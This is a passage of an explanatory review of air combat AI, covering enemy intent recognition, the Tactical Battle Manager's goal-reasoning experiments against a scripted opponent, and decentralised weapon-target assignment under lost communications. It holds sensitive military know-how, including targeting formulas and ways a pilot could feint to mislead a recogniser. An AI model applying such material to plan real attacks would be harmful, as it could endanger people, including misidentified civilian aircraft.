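The developers built their library by running simulations in which they knew every aircraft's true behaviour. Most behaviours look like All Out Aggressive until the aircraft does something that sets it apart. A Safety Aggressive aircraft, for example, flies exactly like an All Out Aggressive one until it turns away from a missile. The library therefore contained cases with nearly identical descriptions but different labels. The developers usually deleted both cases in such a pair, but if the match was almost perfect and one case was All Out Aggressive, they kept that one. This probably made the recogniser more likely to classify an ambiguous approach as All Out Aggressive.

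The developers tested the software in two-against-two fights based on three scenarios. In one, the teams flew straight at each other, and in the others the hostile pair approached from the right or the left. Each scenario had ten trials with random variations in starting positions, headings and behaviours. The developers limited these variations so that the hostile aircraft would nearly always come within radar range. The library came from other random trials of the same scenarios.

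Accuracy was the fraction of time for which the recogniser gave the right label, measured from the point when the behaviours could be told apart. Average accuracy was 0.55 with equal weights for the present and the past, and 0.50 without the memory features. A random guess among four behaviours would be right 0.25 of the time. The recogniser also did better than a baseline that picked a new behaviour at random every 60 seconds. Equal weighting was the best of eleven weightings that the developers tried on these trials, so 0.55 may slightly overstate the recogniser's accuracy.

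The statistical support is a little unclear because the paper prints "greater than" signs with its p-values (the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large). If the developers meant "less than", the recogniser's advantage over the random baseline at equal weights (0.01) and the benefit of memory (0.04) both meet the usual 0.05 standard, but the broader claim that the recogniser beats the baseline at every weighting (0.08) does not.

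Accuracy started at about 0.25, rose as observations accumulated, and later became erratic, partly because an aircraft could trigger a feature unintentionally. For example, a Safety Aggressive aircraft trying to leave might still be within an opponent's radar and missile range, and the recogniser would then label it All Out Aggressive.

The scoring rule is fair, since no recogniser could tell identical movements apart. But a battle manager needs the answer sooner, because its decision to shoot depends partly on whether the opponent will turn away or keep coming. Often the opponent reveals this only in its response to the shot. The 2017 version of the TBM avoided the problem by dropping the distinction and classifying an aircraft only as attacking or evading at that moment.

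### Correcting a wrong briefing

Forecasts also depend on the opposing aircraft's capabilities, which the briefing may get wrong. If it understates the range of an opponent's missiles, Flanking Hostile will raise the alarm too late, and the simulator will favour plans that bring the TBM's aircraft too close. The 2015 recogniser treated the hostile aircraft's capabilities as known.

The TBM's developers worked on two remedies. A second recogniser from 2015 stored each hostile aircraft's goal along with its movements. The added goal information improved recognition, and the program could detect when it had assumed the wrong goal and often correct it.

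In 2017 they had the software learn models of how different aircraft and missiles behave, and use them to classify each opponent's aircraft type and weapons. The software then compared these classifications with stored examples of whole teams to find the likely combinations. Suppose three of four opponents appear to be the same type of fighter with long-range missiles, and the software has barely observed the fourth. If most stored teams with three such fighters have a tanker as the fourth aircraft, a tanker is a reasonable guess. In simulation, this method identified teams more accurately than the learned models alone, and it still worked well when there were few chances to observe an aircraft, when the scenarios were noisy, and when the models had large errors.

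Stored teams can help only if the opponent fields a familiar one. In *A data-knowledge dual-driven method for formation target intention recognition*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a related method for air defence commanders. It infers the intent of a whole formation by combining data with prior knowledge that may be incomplete, and a person can follow its reasoning steps.

### Accuracy in recent work

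Reported accuracy is much higher than 0.55 for newer recognisers. In *A BiLSTM+Attention Method for Predicting the Intentions of Air Combat Targets*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported 96.56 percent accuracy in two-against-two fights. They use one neural network to predict an aircraft's path and another to classify its intention from a sequence of measurements.

Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026) report 93 percent accuracy in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*. Their software sorts aircraft into eight types, including airliners and civilian helicopters, then labels each aircraft hostile, non-hostile or suspicious. It analyzes one second of data at a time and combines the results as more data arrives, which suits air combat better than waiting for a complete track. The whole calculation takes about 0.02 seconds or less.

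The software can also represent uncertainty, which the TBM's labels cannot. When two similar types have nearly equal support, it assigns most of their combined belief to the pair. For example, if the belief in "bomber" is 0.5 and in "airliner" 0.3, it leaves 0.125 and 0.075 on the individual types and assigns 0.6 to "bomber or airliner". If the beliefs are 0.75 and 0.05, the pair receives only 0.1. Bhutia and colleagues argue that a pilot is better off with an uncertain answer than with a wrong one. They count a pair as correct if it contains the true type, which helps explain the software's 88 percent accuracy on aircraft types.

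The data behind the 93 percent figure are synthetic, and an aircraft counts as attacking if it points at the observer and comes closer. The correct intent label follows from this geometry and the aircraft's type, and the classifier receives measures of both. The figure therefore shows how well the software reproduces its designers' definitions from imperfect data, but is weak evidence of how well it can tell whether a pilot intends to attack. The simulated airliners also fly at only 75 to 105 metres a second, less than half of normal cruising speed. When the researchers added random noise to the inputs, accuracy on intent fell to 81 percent at a middle setting and 75 percent at the highest.

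Bhutia and colleagues point out that researchers in this field have no common public dataset and that each group defines intentions differently. The figures of 93 and 96.56 percent therefore can't be ranked against each other or against the 55 percent from 2015.

A test on small drones gives a better idea of what happens when an opponent does something new. *AeroIntent* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 990 flights near a monitored site, using 22 programs that each fly a different pattern. Each flight had one of five intents: transit, reconnaissance, probing, strike or escape. For each intent, the researchers kept one program out of training, and they tested only on those programs. A recogniser might therefore learn escape from one pattern and have to recognise it in another.

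Under these conditions, their best system, which used radar positions, measures calculated from them, and one camera image, labelled 71.56 percent of flights correctly. On a score that weights each intent equally and penalises both misses and false alarms, it achieved about 70 out of 100, compared with about 62 for the best system that used only the flight path. The lower score is more relevant to long-range combat, where cameras would not provide a useful image. The drones flew within 500 metres of the sensor, so the results don't transfer directly to that setting, but they suggest that recognisers lose a lot of accuracy when tactics change, even without deliberate deception.

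Some researchers don't assign labels to intent. Fu and Yang (2026), in *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat*, use "intent" to mean an enemy's predicted path, which they feed to a learned program that steers a reconnaissance drone past enemy aircraft. The drone succeeded in 88 percent of its missions, but that figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the predictions. A predicted path is easy to check against the path the aircraft then flies, but it doesn't explain why the aircraft is flying that way. A battle manager may need the reason to predict how the aircraft will respond to an attack.

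### Feints and bystanders

An opponent who knows how a recogniser works can try to mislead it. A pilot could exploit the TBM's target rule by keeping the aircraft's nose steadily on one opponent, then turning towards another at the last moment. One of the 2015 recogniser's memory features, "has disengaged", is either true or false, so a single staged retreat could make an aircraft look cautious for the rest of the fight.

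Bhutia and colleagues' software discards its accumulated belief about intent when new evidence conflicts with it strongly enough. This helps when an aircraft really changes its behaviour. Accuracy was 93 percent, compared with 85 percent for the standard way of combining evidence, which lacks this rule. But one second of misleading movement might also erase all the accumulated belief. The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't model deceptive or cooperative behaviour, both of which they describe as common in real combat.

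The TBM could also misread civilian aircraft, even though they are not trying to mislead it, because its models have only four types of object: friendly and hostile aircraft, and friendly and hostile missiles. If an airliner entered the simulation as a hostile aircraft and cruised towards the TBM, the TBM would label it as attacking because it would be flying fast and high and facing its supposed target. If it flew past, it might trigger Opportunistic Target, because an aircraft that holds its course and ignores others is easy to approach from behind. The 2015 recogniser would probably label it Oblivious, which is intended for an enemy that hasn't noticed its opponents.

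This did not matter in tests where every aircraft belonged to one side or the other. In real airspace, something outside the recogniser would first have to exclude civilian aircraft, such as a briefing that limits fire to targets a commander has marked. Attackers have a legal duty to distinguish civilian aircraft from military targets.

Adding civilian categories only partly solves the problem. Bhutia and colleagues define an approaching airliner as suspicious and a departing one as non-hostile. However, they place "bomber or airliner" in the same threat group as military helicopters, and they define approaching members of that group as either hostile or suspicious. An airliner that the software can't distinguish from a bomber could therefore count as hostile for flying towards the observer. Airliners usually broadcast their identity and follow established routes, but this classifier uses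 only movement and radar reflection.

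## The test of goal reasoning against scripted agents

The main evidence that the Tactical Battle Manager (TBM) works is an experiment its developers published in 2017. Four simulated aircraft, each running its own copy of the TBM, fought four aircraft that followed a script. The TBM team won 165 of 200 fights and lost 5. That margin is far too large to be luck, but it is harder to tell how much of it came from goal reasoning.

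### The opponent and the set-up

The scripted team ran RIPR, the Reactive Integrated Planning aRchitecture. Former pilots helped build it as a behaviour tree, and it could pursue targets, attack and escape from danger. Kamrud (2015), in *Unified Behavior Framework for Discrete Event Simulation Systems*, describes behaviour trees as the only method of agent design that the AFSIM simulator then used, so RIPR was a reasonable example of ordinary practice. Kamrud also warns that committing to a single method restricts what agents can do and can require a lot of testing in unusual cases. The TBM's developers call RIPR competent, but they give no results for it against human pilots or other programs.

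All the aircraft were modelled on the F-16. Each team started in a column with 10 nautical miles (about 19 kilometres) between neighbours, and the two teams were 45 nautical miles (about 83 kilometres) apart. The developers then shifted every aircraft at random by up to 4 nautical miles north or south and 4 east or west. They generated 100 starts and ran each one twice, swapping the teams' positions for the second run. If a start left one aircraft isolated, each team fought from that position once.

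A run ended when one team had no aircraft left or when 20 minutes had passed. Two aircraft flying towards each other, each at 300 metres a second, would close the initial gap in less than two and a half minutes, so there was time for several attacks. The TBM's initial goal was to destroy all opponents while keeping its own team's casualties low.

### The result against the script

The TBM team won 165 runs, lost 5 and drew 30. It destroyed 756 aircraft, and RIPR's team destroyed 224. If every lost aircraft was a kill for the other side, the exchange ratio (opposing aircraft destroyed divided by own aircraft lost) and the TBM team's average losses were:

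exchange ratio = 756 / 224 ≈ 3.4

own losses per run = 224 / 200 ≈ 1.1 of 4 aircraft

RIPR's team lost about 3.8 of its 4 aircraft per run.

The TBM team was usually close to winning when a run ended in a draw. Its 165 wins account for 165 × 4 = 660 kills, which leaves 96 for the other 35 runs. It can have made at most three kills in each of its five defeats, or 15 in all, so it made at least 81 in the 30 draws. That is an average of at least 2.7 per draw, when the most it could make without winning was three. In a typical draw, then, one scripted aircraft was still flying when time ran out, and it may have been retreating. The developers describe forcing the enemy to retreat as a way to succeed in this kind of combat, but they gave no credit for it in their scoring.

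The developers also express the result as a 3,200 percent increase in wins, which is (165 − 5) / 5. The percentage is this large mainly because the denominator is small. If RIPR had won ten runs instead of five, the increase would have been 1,550 percent.

Wins also exaggerate differences in skill, because the first team to make four kills takes the whole run. Suppose, as a simplification, that the TBM team has the same chance *p* of making each successive kill, and that *q* = 1 − *p* is RIPR's chance. From the totals, *p* = 756 / 980, or about 0.77. Without a time limit, the TBM team's chance of reaching four kills first would be:

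P(win) = p⁴ × (1 + 4q + 10q² + 20q³) ≈ 0.95

The TBM actually won 165 of the 170 decided runs, or 97 percent. An advantage of about three to one in individual kills is therefore enough to win nearly every decided run, so the exchange ratio is a better guide than the win rate to how much stronger the TBM was.

### Simplifying one part at a time

The developers ran an ablation study, which removes or simplifies parts of a system to measure what each contributes. They made five versions of the TBM, each with a different part simplified, and a sixth with all five simplified. Each version fought the full TBM over the same 200 runs.

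| Part simplified | What the simplified version did | Full TBM won–lost–drew | Full TBM's exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal Manager | Considered only the nearest opponent as a target | 118–54–28 | 1.28 |
| Planner | Flew only direct routes, with no flanking | 106–67–27 | 1.14 |
| Prediction | Gave its forecasts random desire scores | 112–50–38 | 1.21 |
| Behaviour recognition | Stopped after the first 15 seconds | 99–63–38 | 1.19 |
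| Discrepancy detection | Kept only the Incoming Missile detector | 124–53–23 | 1.28 |
| All five | All of the above | 127–50–23 | 1.32 |

The full TBM beat every other version, and the developers report that each difference was statistically significant (p < 0.01). A rough check supports this even for the closest match, against the version with limited behaviour recognition. The full TBM won 99 of the 162 decided runs in that match. Two equally good teams would be expected to win 81 each, with a standard deviation of about 6, so 99 wins is nearly three standard deviations above an even split.

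The ranking of the parts is less certain. With 200 runs, chance typically moves a win count of this size by about 7 either way, so 112, 118, 124 and 127 wins are practically the same result. The simplifications also differ in severity. Flying only direct routes is a cruder way to plan, but random desire scores are worse than a crude forecast because they can make the TBM falsely detect that the fight has departed from expectations.

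The last row is the most surprising because simplifying all five parts reduced performance about as much as simplifying discrepancy detection alone. The full TBM won 118 / 54 ≈ 2.2 runs for each one it lost to the version with the simpler Goal Manager, and the ratios for the other four parts were 1.6, 2.2, 1.6 and 2.3. If the parts had contributed independently, the ratio for the version with all five simplifications should have been the product of the unrounded ratios, about 28. It was 127 / 50, or about 2.5.

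A likely reason is that the parts rely on one another's output, so when one works badly, improving the others helps less. Some faults may also cancel out. For example, random desire scores should set off false alarms in the Expectations Violated detector, but the version with all five simplifications has no such detector. The developers concluded that the TBM needs every component to perform best. That fits the results, but the rows should not be added up as if each showed a separate share of the TBM's performance.

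The table also shows that the full TBM lost 1.1 of its four aircraft per run against the RIPR script, but between 2.7 and 2.9 against versions of itself. It had the same instruction to limit casualties in both cases, so its low casualties against RIPR owed a lot to the weakness of the opponent.

### How much came from goal reasoning

The developers also ran the version with all five simplifications against RIPR. It won 133 runs, lost 23 and drew 44. Its margin of 110 wins was about two-thirds of the full TBM's margin of 160, so most of the advantage over the script didn't depend on the refined parts.

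Much of the two versions' success must come from features they shared, namely the experts' plan templates and the ability to respond to an unexpected missile. The developers conjecture that RIPR lost because no behaviour tree could cover every unexpected event, whereas the TBM could change its goal or its plan. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out simpler explanations. For example, the experts who wrote the TBM's templates may just have supplied better tactics than the experts who advised on RIPR.

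Every version could change goals, including the one with the simplified Goal Manager, which chose its targets less carefully. The closest thing to a test of goal reasoning is the version with a single detector, which changed goals far less often. Aha reports that the Expectations Violated, Opportunistic Target and Flanking Hostile detectors, in that order, triggered most of the full TBM's goal changes. The single-detector version had none of these three, and it lost to the full TBM by 53 runs to 124. The comparison is imperfect because a discrepancy can also lead the TBM to make a new plan for its current goal.

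A direct test would have given one team the full planner and a fixed goal. If McKenney and Ruml are right that good planning can substitute for goal reasoning, that team would fight nearly as well as the full TBM. The 2017 results don't rule this out.

### Limits of the design

The TBM had an unusual advantage because it tried out its plans in a lightweight version of AFSIM, the same software the developers used to score it. The lightweight version was cruder, but a real aircraft would have no simulator so closely related to the world in which it fought. Its model of enemy missiles or radar might be wrong in ways nobody had noticed. The developers could have tested the effect of such errors by giving the internal simulator false information about the opponents' missiles, but they report no such test. The version with random desire scores is a poor substitute, because an inaccurate model is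 usually wrong in a consistent direction.

The 100 starts were also variations on one arrangement. The random shifts always left two aircraft that started directly opposite each other between 37 and 53 nautical miles apart along the line between the teams. The teams always had equal numbers, and neither started with an ambush or a base to defend. The developers don't mention any errors in the briefings for these runs, although the TBM was meant to cope with such errors.

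The test also used only one scripted opponent. A program may happen to exploit a weakness particular to one script, so the usual safeguard is to test against several scripts written by different people. No people flew on either side, and there was no civilian traffic. In separate trials, fighter pilots led TBM wingmen, but Aha reports only the pilots' opinions from those trials.

Although the fights were four against four, they only partly tested teamwork. The TBM aircraft shared sensor data and could take a teammate's safety into account, but each chose its own goal and plan. When the developers published the results, they listed small-team tactics, such as surrounding an opponent or creating a diversion, as future work.

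Aha's article from the following year gives the same results, 165 wins to 5 against RIPR and 127 to 50 against the version with all five simplifications, but describes the TBM in that study as already having the learned missile model and the cooperative tactics. It also still lists small-team tactics as future work. The terms may mean different things in the two accounts, or the later one may combine descriptions of two versions. If the aircraft did have these additions, they could explain part of the advantage over RIPR, and the ablations would not show this because none removed either addition.

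### Replication and learned opponents

No one appears to have independently replicated the experiment. The 2018 ablation study by Karneeb and colleagues came from the same group. Outsiders would find it hard to repeat the work because AFSIM is not openly available.

There also seems to be no published air combat match between a goal-reasoning agent and a learned one. A natural candidate for the learned agent was ALPHA, which Ernest, Carroll and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control*. ALPHA uses fuzzy rules, which treat conditions as matters of degree, such as how close an enemy is on a scale from 0 to 1. A genetic algorithm improved these rules by repeatedly keeping the best performers, combining them and making small random changes. Aha mentions ALPHA as another agent for AFSIM but reports no contest between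 it and the TBM. According to New Atlas, ALPHA consistently outperformed baseline programs used by the Air Force Research Laboratory. Even if RIPR was one of them, victories over it by both ALPHA and the TBM wouldn't show which of the two was better.

Learned agents are also hard to compare with one another because studies rarely share a simulator. Gorton and colleagues sorted the machine-learning research on air combat into 24 groups of studies and found no simulator in more than three of them. The main exception was the Not So Grand Challenge, in which the Air Force Research Laboratory paid nine companies to develop agents and try them in a shared testbed. Its scenarios were one against one and two against two, smaller than the TBM's fights.

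Outside air combat, some researchers have combined the two approaches. In *Goal Reasoning by Selecting Subgoals with Deep Q-Learning*, Núñez-Molina, Nikolov and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to help choose the next subgoal in simple video games, such as which gem to collect, and left the route to a conventional planner. The network estimated how many moves it would take in total to finish the level after choosing each possible subgoal, and the software picked the one with the lowest estimate. On complex levels, this took far less planning time than giving the planner the whole problem, and the plans were still good. The games had no opponents or random events, and the researchers compared their system only with a planner, not with an agent that had learned to play without one. A similar network could replace the experts' rules for choosing goals in the TBM, but it would have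 to learn from fights in which the other side also adapts.

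## How targets and tasks are divided among the aircraft

Aircraft running the Tactical Battle Manager (TBM) share sensor data but choose their goals separately, and nothing in the published design stops two of them from attacking the same opponent while no one attacks another. Avoiding this is an assignment problem, in which the software has to decide which aircraft does which task so that the team as a whole does best.

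### The weapon-target assignment problem

The standard version of the problem concerns shots and targets. Each target *j* has a value wⱼ, which expresses how much the team wants to destroy it. Let pᵢⱼ be the probability that shot *i* destroys target *j*, and let xᵢⱼ be 1 if the team assigns shot *i* to target *j* and 0 if it doesn't. Each shot can go to only one target. The aim is to minimise the total value expected to survive:

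minimise Σⱼ wⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^(xᵢⱼ)

The product is the chance that target *j* survives every shot assigned to it, assuming the shots succeed or fail independently. Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Marginal Return*, trace this formula to a 1958 paper by Alan Manne. They add the cost of each weapon used, which discourages shots that would achieve little. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) instead treats cost as a separate objective, so a commander can see how much damage each increase in spending would add.

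In an invented example, target A is worth 10 and target B is worth 6. Aircraft 1 has a 0.8 probability of success against A and 0.7 against B, while aircraft 2 has 0.7 against A and 0.2 against B. Each aircraft has one shot.

| Aircraft 1 attacks | Aircraft 2 attacks | Value expected to survive | Value expected to be destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 10 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.8 = 6.8 | 9.2 |
| A | A | 10 × 0.2 × 0.3 + 6 = 6.6 | 9.4 |
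| B | A | 10 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.3 = 4.8 | 11.2 |
| B | B | 10 + 6 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 11.44 | 4.56 |

Aircraft 1's best target is A, where it can expect to destroy a value of 8. But if aircraft 1 takes A, aircraft 2 can add at most 1.4, for a team total of at most 9.4. Sending aircraft 1 to B and aircraft 2 to A yields 11.2, because aircraft 1 is almost as effective against B as against A, while aircraft 2 is nearly useless against B.

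The number of possible assignments grows quickly as missiles and targets are added. If each of 16 different missiles can be assigned to one of eight targets or held back, there are 9¹⁶, or about 1.9 quadrillion, assignments. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method always finds the best one in a time that stays manageable as the numbers grow.

The formula also describes a single moment. In combat the probabilities change as the aircraft manoeuvre, so dynamic versions solve the problem repeatedly. One common approach, called shoot-look-shoot, is to fire some weapons, observe the result, then reassign the rest.

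### One central planner

The most direct solution is to have one computer plan for all the aircraft. Each aircraft reports its position, its remaining weapons and the targets it can see, and the computer sends back an order for each one. In large problems, the computer usually has to use a good answer instead of the best one. A method from 1959 called maximum marginal return assigns one shot at a time, always picking the one that reduces the surviving value most. In the example, it would send aircraft 1 and then aircraft 2 against A, for a total of 9.4, which is 84 percent of the best possible result.

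Mammadov and colleagues describe a central planner as a communication bottleneck and a single point of failure. An aircraft that loses contact can only continue with its last order, which may be to attack a target that a teammate has since destroyed. The planner cannot determine whether the silent aircraft is still flying, so it may leave a target unattacked if it doesn't send a replacement, or have two aircraft attack the same target if it does.

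A designer can avoid sending orders by giving every aircraft its own copy of the planner. The copies will reach the same assignment if they start with the same information and follow the same rules, but may not if their information differs. Suppose aircraft 1 in the example never receives the report of target B. Its planner has data only on target A, so it assigns both aircraft to A. Aircraft 2 has data on both targets, so its planner chooses the crossed assignment, with aircraft 2 attacking A and aircraft 1 attacking B. As a result, both aircraft attack A and neither attacks B, although each planner's assignment was correct for the data it had.

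A Lockheed Martin patent offers a compromise. In Appleby, Franke and colleagues (2008), in *Collaborative system for a team of unmanned vehicles*, a team plan sits above the plans of individual aircraft, and the software tries to repair problems at the lowest level first:

1. It makes a new plan for the affected aircraft alone.
2. If that fails, it tries to pass the aircraft's tasks to teammates.
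3. If the teammates can't take them, it makes a new plan for the whole team.
4. If that fails too, it alerts whoever controls the team, typically someone in a crewed aircraft, and waits for instructions.

The first step requires no negotiation with teammates, so a team that can solve most of its problems at that step will depend less on its radios. The patent describes a design but gives no evidence of how well it performs.

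### Auctions

In an auction, aircraft bid for targets according to how much they expect to achieve against them. No money changes hands, but a rising price can show which aircraft has the best alternative. In the example, target A is worth 8 to aircraft 1 and 7 to aircraft 2, while B is worth 4.2 and 1.2. Both bid for A at first. Once the price of A passes 3.8, aircraft 1 does better by taking B, whose price is still zero, because 8 − 3.8 = 4.2. Aircraft 2 would have kept bidding until the price reached 5.8, so it wins A, and the team arrives at the crossed assignment.

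If one aircraft acts as auctioneer, its loss stops the auction. If a bid is lost in transmission, the target may go to a less suitable aircraft, and a winner that never receives its award will leave its target uncovered.

*Multi-Agent Algorithms for Collective Behavior* (2021) describes an auction without an auctioneer, in which each participant keeps its own copy of the highest price and top bidder for every task. This requires a lot of communication because participants must relay prices to the whole team. A simpler auction awards one task at a time. According to *Decentralized dynamic task allocation for UAVs with limited communication range* (2018), it suits changing situations poorly because it needs team-wide contact and an unpredictable number of message rounds.

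### Bidding and settling conflicts with neighbours

Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, introduced two methods that need neither an auctioneer nor direct contact between all members of a team. The consensus-based auction algorithm (CBAA) gives each aircraft one task. The consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA) gives each an ordered list of tasks, called a bundle, and works as follows:

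1. Each aircraft builds its list without communicating. It repeatedly adds the task that would improve its own score most, skipping any for which it knows of a higher bid.
2. It sends its neighbours its record of the highest bid for each task and who made it.
3. If a neighbour's record contains a higher bid for one of its tasks, it gives up that task and every task it added afterwards, because their scores assumed that it would carry out the one it has lost.
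4. The aircraft repeat these steps until the lists stop changing.

The lists often overlap after the first step, and the aircraft use the messages to remove the overlap. *Consensus Based Task Allocation for Angles-Only Local Catalog Maintenance of Satellite Systems* (2026) applies CBBA to satellites. It describes CBBA's solutions as near optimal and notes that the algorithm still works when participants have different information about the situation. If each extra task adds less to the score than the one before, CBBA always achieves at least half of the best possible score.

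These methods can miss the best assignment even in a small problem. In the example, aircraft 1 bids 8 for target A and aircraft 2 bids 7, so aircraft 2 takes B instead, which adds 1.2 for a total of 9.2. Unlike bids in the auction with rising prices, these bids don't reflect how much each aircraft would lose by switching to its second choice.

Lost messages can cause both kinds of error. If aircraft 2 never receives the bid of 8, it still lists itself as the winner of A, and both aircraft attack A. Or suppose aircraft 1 wins A and then withdraws because it is low on fuel. If the message releasing A doesn't arrive, aircraft 2 continues to treat A as taken, and no aircraft attacks it.

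Newly detected opponents add tasks while the team is still dividing the old ones. *Partial Replanning for Decentralized Dynamic Task Allocation*, by Buckman, How and Choi, extends CBBA so that a team can allocate new tasks quickly without reallocating all the existing ones.

### Several shots at one target

CBAA and CBBA assign each task to only one aircraft, but an important target may justify two or more shots. The second shot's value depends on whether the first will be fired, so the software can't consider the bids separately. Mammadov and colleagues' method, Distributed Marginal Return (DMR), instead has aircraft bid for changes to the current assignment. Each bid is the amount by which one change would reduce the surviving value if nothing else changed. Every aircraft collects all the bids, accepts the highest, deletes any others that involve the same weapon or the same targets, and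 then accepts the highest remaining bid. Mammadov and colleagues prove that the accepted bids add up to exactly the total reduction in surviving value, because no two of them affect the same target.

Applied to the example, with no cost for using a weapon, DMR finds the best assignment in three rounds:

| Round | Change accepted | Value expected to be destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aircraft 1 takes A and aircraft 2 takes B | 9.2 |
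| 2 | Aircraft 2 moves from B to A | 9.4 |
| 3 | Aircraft 1 moves from A to B | 11.2 |

Assigning a second aircraft to A in the second round gains only 0.2, but it frees aircraft 1 to leave. A team might stop after two rounds to limit its radio use, since an opponent can locate aircraft by their transmissions, but it would then miss most of the improvement.

Mammadov and colleagues tested DMR on 100 random problems with up to 30 targets, 15 aircraft or other platforms, and 10 weapons per platform. After one round of messages, DMR's median result was clearly better than that of CBAA or GRAPE, a game-theory method that accepts changes from only one participant per round. On problems small enough to check every assignment, DMR came very close to the best one within one or two rounds.

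Mammadov and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with CBAA is lopsided. Their settings imply an average of about 44 weapons and 15.5 targets per problem, and CBAA can assign only one weapon to each target, so it had to leave most of the weapons unused.

DMR also depends heavily on its radio links. Each aircraft waits for bids from the entire team before it accepts any, so one silent aircraft could stall the others. The design assumes that an aircraft doesn't know how many teammates it has, so it is unclear how it would know when to stop waiting. The experiments included no lost messages.

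All these bidding methods have trouble with tasks that need two aircraft. *A Differential Game Approach for Beyond Visual Range Tactics* (Garcia, Casbeer and colleagues, 2020) analyses two interceptors that defend a site on the ground against an approaching aircraft. From some starting positions, neither interceptor can stop the attacker alone, but the two can succeed if they reach firing range at the same moment. If each calculates only what it would achieve alone, it gets zero, so neither bids. A designer could treat the joint interception as a single task for a pair, or assign roles such as leader and wingman in advance. A team can also learn such roles in training.

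### Tests with lost messages

Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, measured how much lost messages affect task allocation. They simulated four robots that had to visit ten known points on a grid, and compared six allocation methods under 25 communication conditions. These ranged from perfect links to severe losses, including losses in bursts and losses that grew with distance. The main experiment consisted of 112,500 simulations.

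In a separate test, five of the methods had to divide all ten points before the robots moved. Lott and Honary called the result viable if the robots' lists covered every point exactly once, and stable if it then stayed the same over repeated rounds. They ran the test under five conditions, and in the harshest, half of all messages were lost.

| Method | How the robots divide the points | Viable and stable in every condition? |
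|---|---|---|
| ACBBA | As in CBBA, but messages can arrive at any time | No |
| PI | Each robot bids for points according to how much they lengthen its route | No |
| DGA | Each robot improves plans for the whole team by trial and selection, and shares changes | No |
| HIPC | Each robot predicts its teammates' plans, then checks them against messages | Yes |
| DMCHBA | Each robot solves the whole team's assignment itself | Yes |

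In both reliable methods, each robot predicts what its teammates will do. DMCHBA had an easy test because every robot started with identical information and sent no messages about the assignment, so no such messages could be lost. The simulations with moving robots were a better test because reports of positions and completed visits could go missing. Averaged over the 24 imperfect conditions, DMCHBA's longest individual route was 24.78 steps, almost as short as DGA's 24.49, which was the best of the six. DMCHBA also needed far less computing time, taking about 5 milliseconds in total to divide ten points with perfect links, compared with about 1.3 seconds for DGA.

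Poor links also change how far ahead a team should commit to tasks. In *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications*, Lott and Honary (2026) varied the maximum length of each robot's task list from 1 to 12. With perfect links, total travel was lowest at a limit of 12 for ACBBA, PI and HIPC. When a quarter of the messages were lost, the best limit for ACBBA and PI fell to 2, and keeping it at 12 increased total travel by 14.4 percent for ACBBA and 7.2 percent for PI. They suggest that long lists leave more outdated commitments in place when messages are lost. HIPC still did well with long lists, perhaps because its predictions partly replace the missing messages.

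Even with perfect links, teams with long lists took longer to finish, because long lists reduced total travel by giving more of the work to fewer robots. For PI, raising the limit from 1 to 12 cut total travel by 23 percent but nearly doubled the longest route. A team that has to deal with several attackers at once would probably want short lists, however good its radios are.

The harm may be greater in air combat than these results suggest. The points on the grid didn't move or fight back, and visiting one twice wasted only some travel, whereas a team can't recover a second missile fired at the same target. Predictions of what a teammate will do are also more reliable when nothing can shoot it down.

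### Systems built for poor communications

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran two programmes on teams with unreliable communication links. The first, Distributed Battle Management (DBM), put software on each aircraft to help pilots and airborne controllers plan and keep track of a fight. According to DARPA's *Distributed Battle Management*, much of the earlier work on planning algorithms had assumed that communications were guaranteed.

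BAE Systems announced in 2018 that it had tested its DBM software over 11 days with seven live flights, some of which combined real and simulated runs. ASDNews (2018) describes two programs in the test. One planned attacks and searches and adapted the plans as the situation changed. The other merged sensor data from several aircraft into a common picture. When a link was available, the software compressed the data and sent the most important items first, which should help limit differences between the aircraft's pictures.

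At the final demonstration in April 2019, two fighter pilots planned a ground attack with up to 14 uncrewed vehicles while engaging several airborne threats. BAE Systems also says in *Distributed Battle Management (DBM) program successfully concludes* (2020) that it has reused the software that matches weapons, sensors and targets. Matching all three is a broader problem than the standard assignment problem, because the aircraft that tracks a target need not be the one that fires at it.

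DARPA's other programme, Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE), was for existing uncrewed aircraft. Previously, an aircraft that lost contact with its operators fell back on its last programmed mission. With CODE, a team that lost contact could still share information and adapt to new targets and threats. In tests at Yuma, Arizona, the aircraft divided mission objectives among themselves with few human commands, according to DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018).

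In the final CODE demonstration, in February 2019, six real RQ-23 Tigersharks flew with up to 14 virtual aircraft in four runs against virtual targets and threats. DARPA (2019) reported that they achieved their objectives even without communications or GPS. The Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft meant to carry CODE eventually, so the software had more time to reach agreement than it would in a fight between jets.

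The DBM and CODE announcements show that such software can run on real aircraft, but not how well it divided the work. They include no counts of duplicated attacks or targets left uncovered, no message loss rates, and no results for a simpler method under the same conditions.

Stottler Henke, a US software company, developed SCOUT (Smart COordination of UAV Teams) first for NASA and then for the US Air Force. SCOUT combines plays, like those in team sports, with software for scheduling and route planning. A play tells each aircraft what to do as events unfold, so a team that has agreed on a play needs fewer messages to carry it out. In its document *SCOUT*, the company states that small groups will be able to work together when communication is impossible, but gives no test results.

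Barnstorm Research's Trust, Refrain and Veto (TReVe) method is for small teams in which each aircraft has uncertain information about its teammates' status and plans, as well as about the enemy. It helps each aircraft keep track of its teammates when they are out of contact. The company reports that TReVe increased mission success in simulation, but does not say by how much.

The US Air Force also recently flew the Common Tactical Edge Network, a new airborne network meant to support distributed battle management in heavily contested conditions, according to Collins in *Aerial networking capability flies at Emerald Flag 25-1*.

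## How a team learns tactics in simulation

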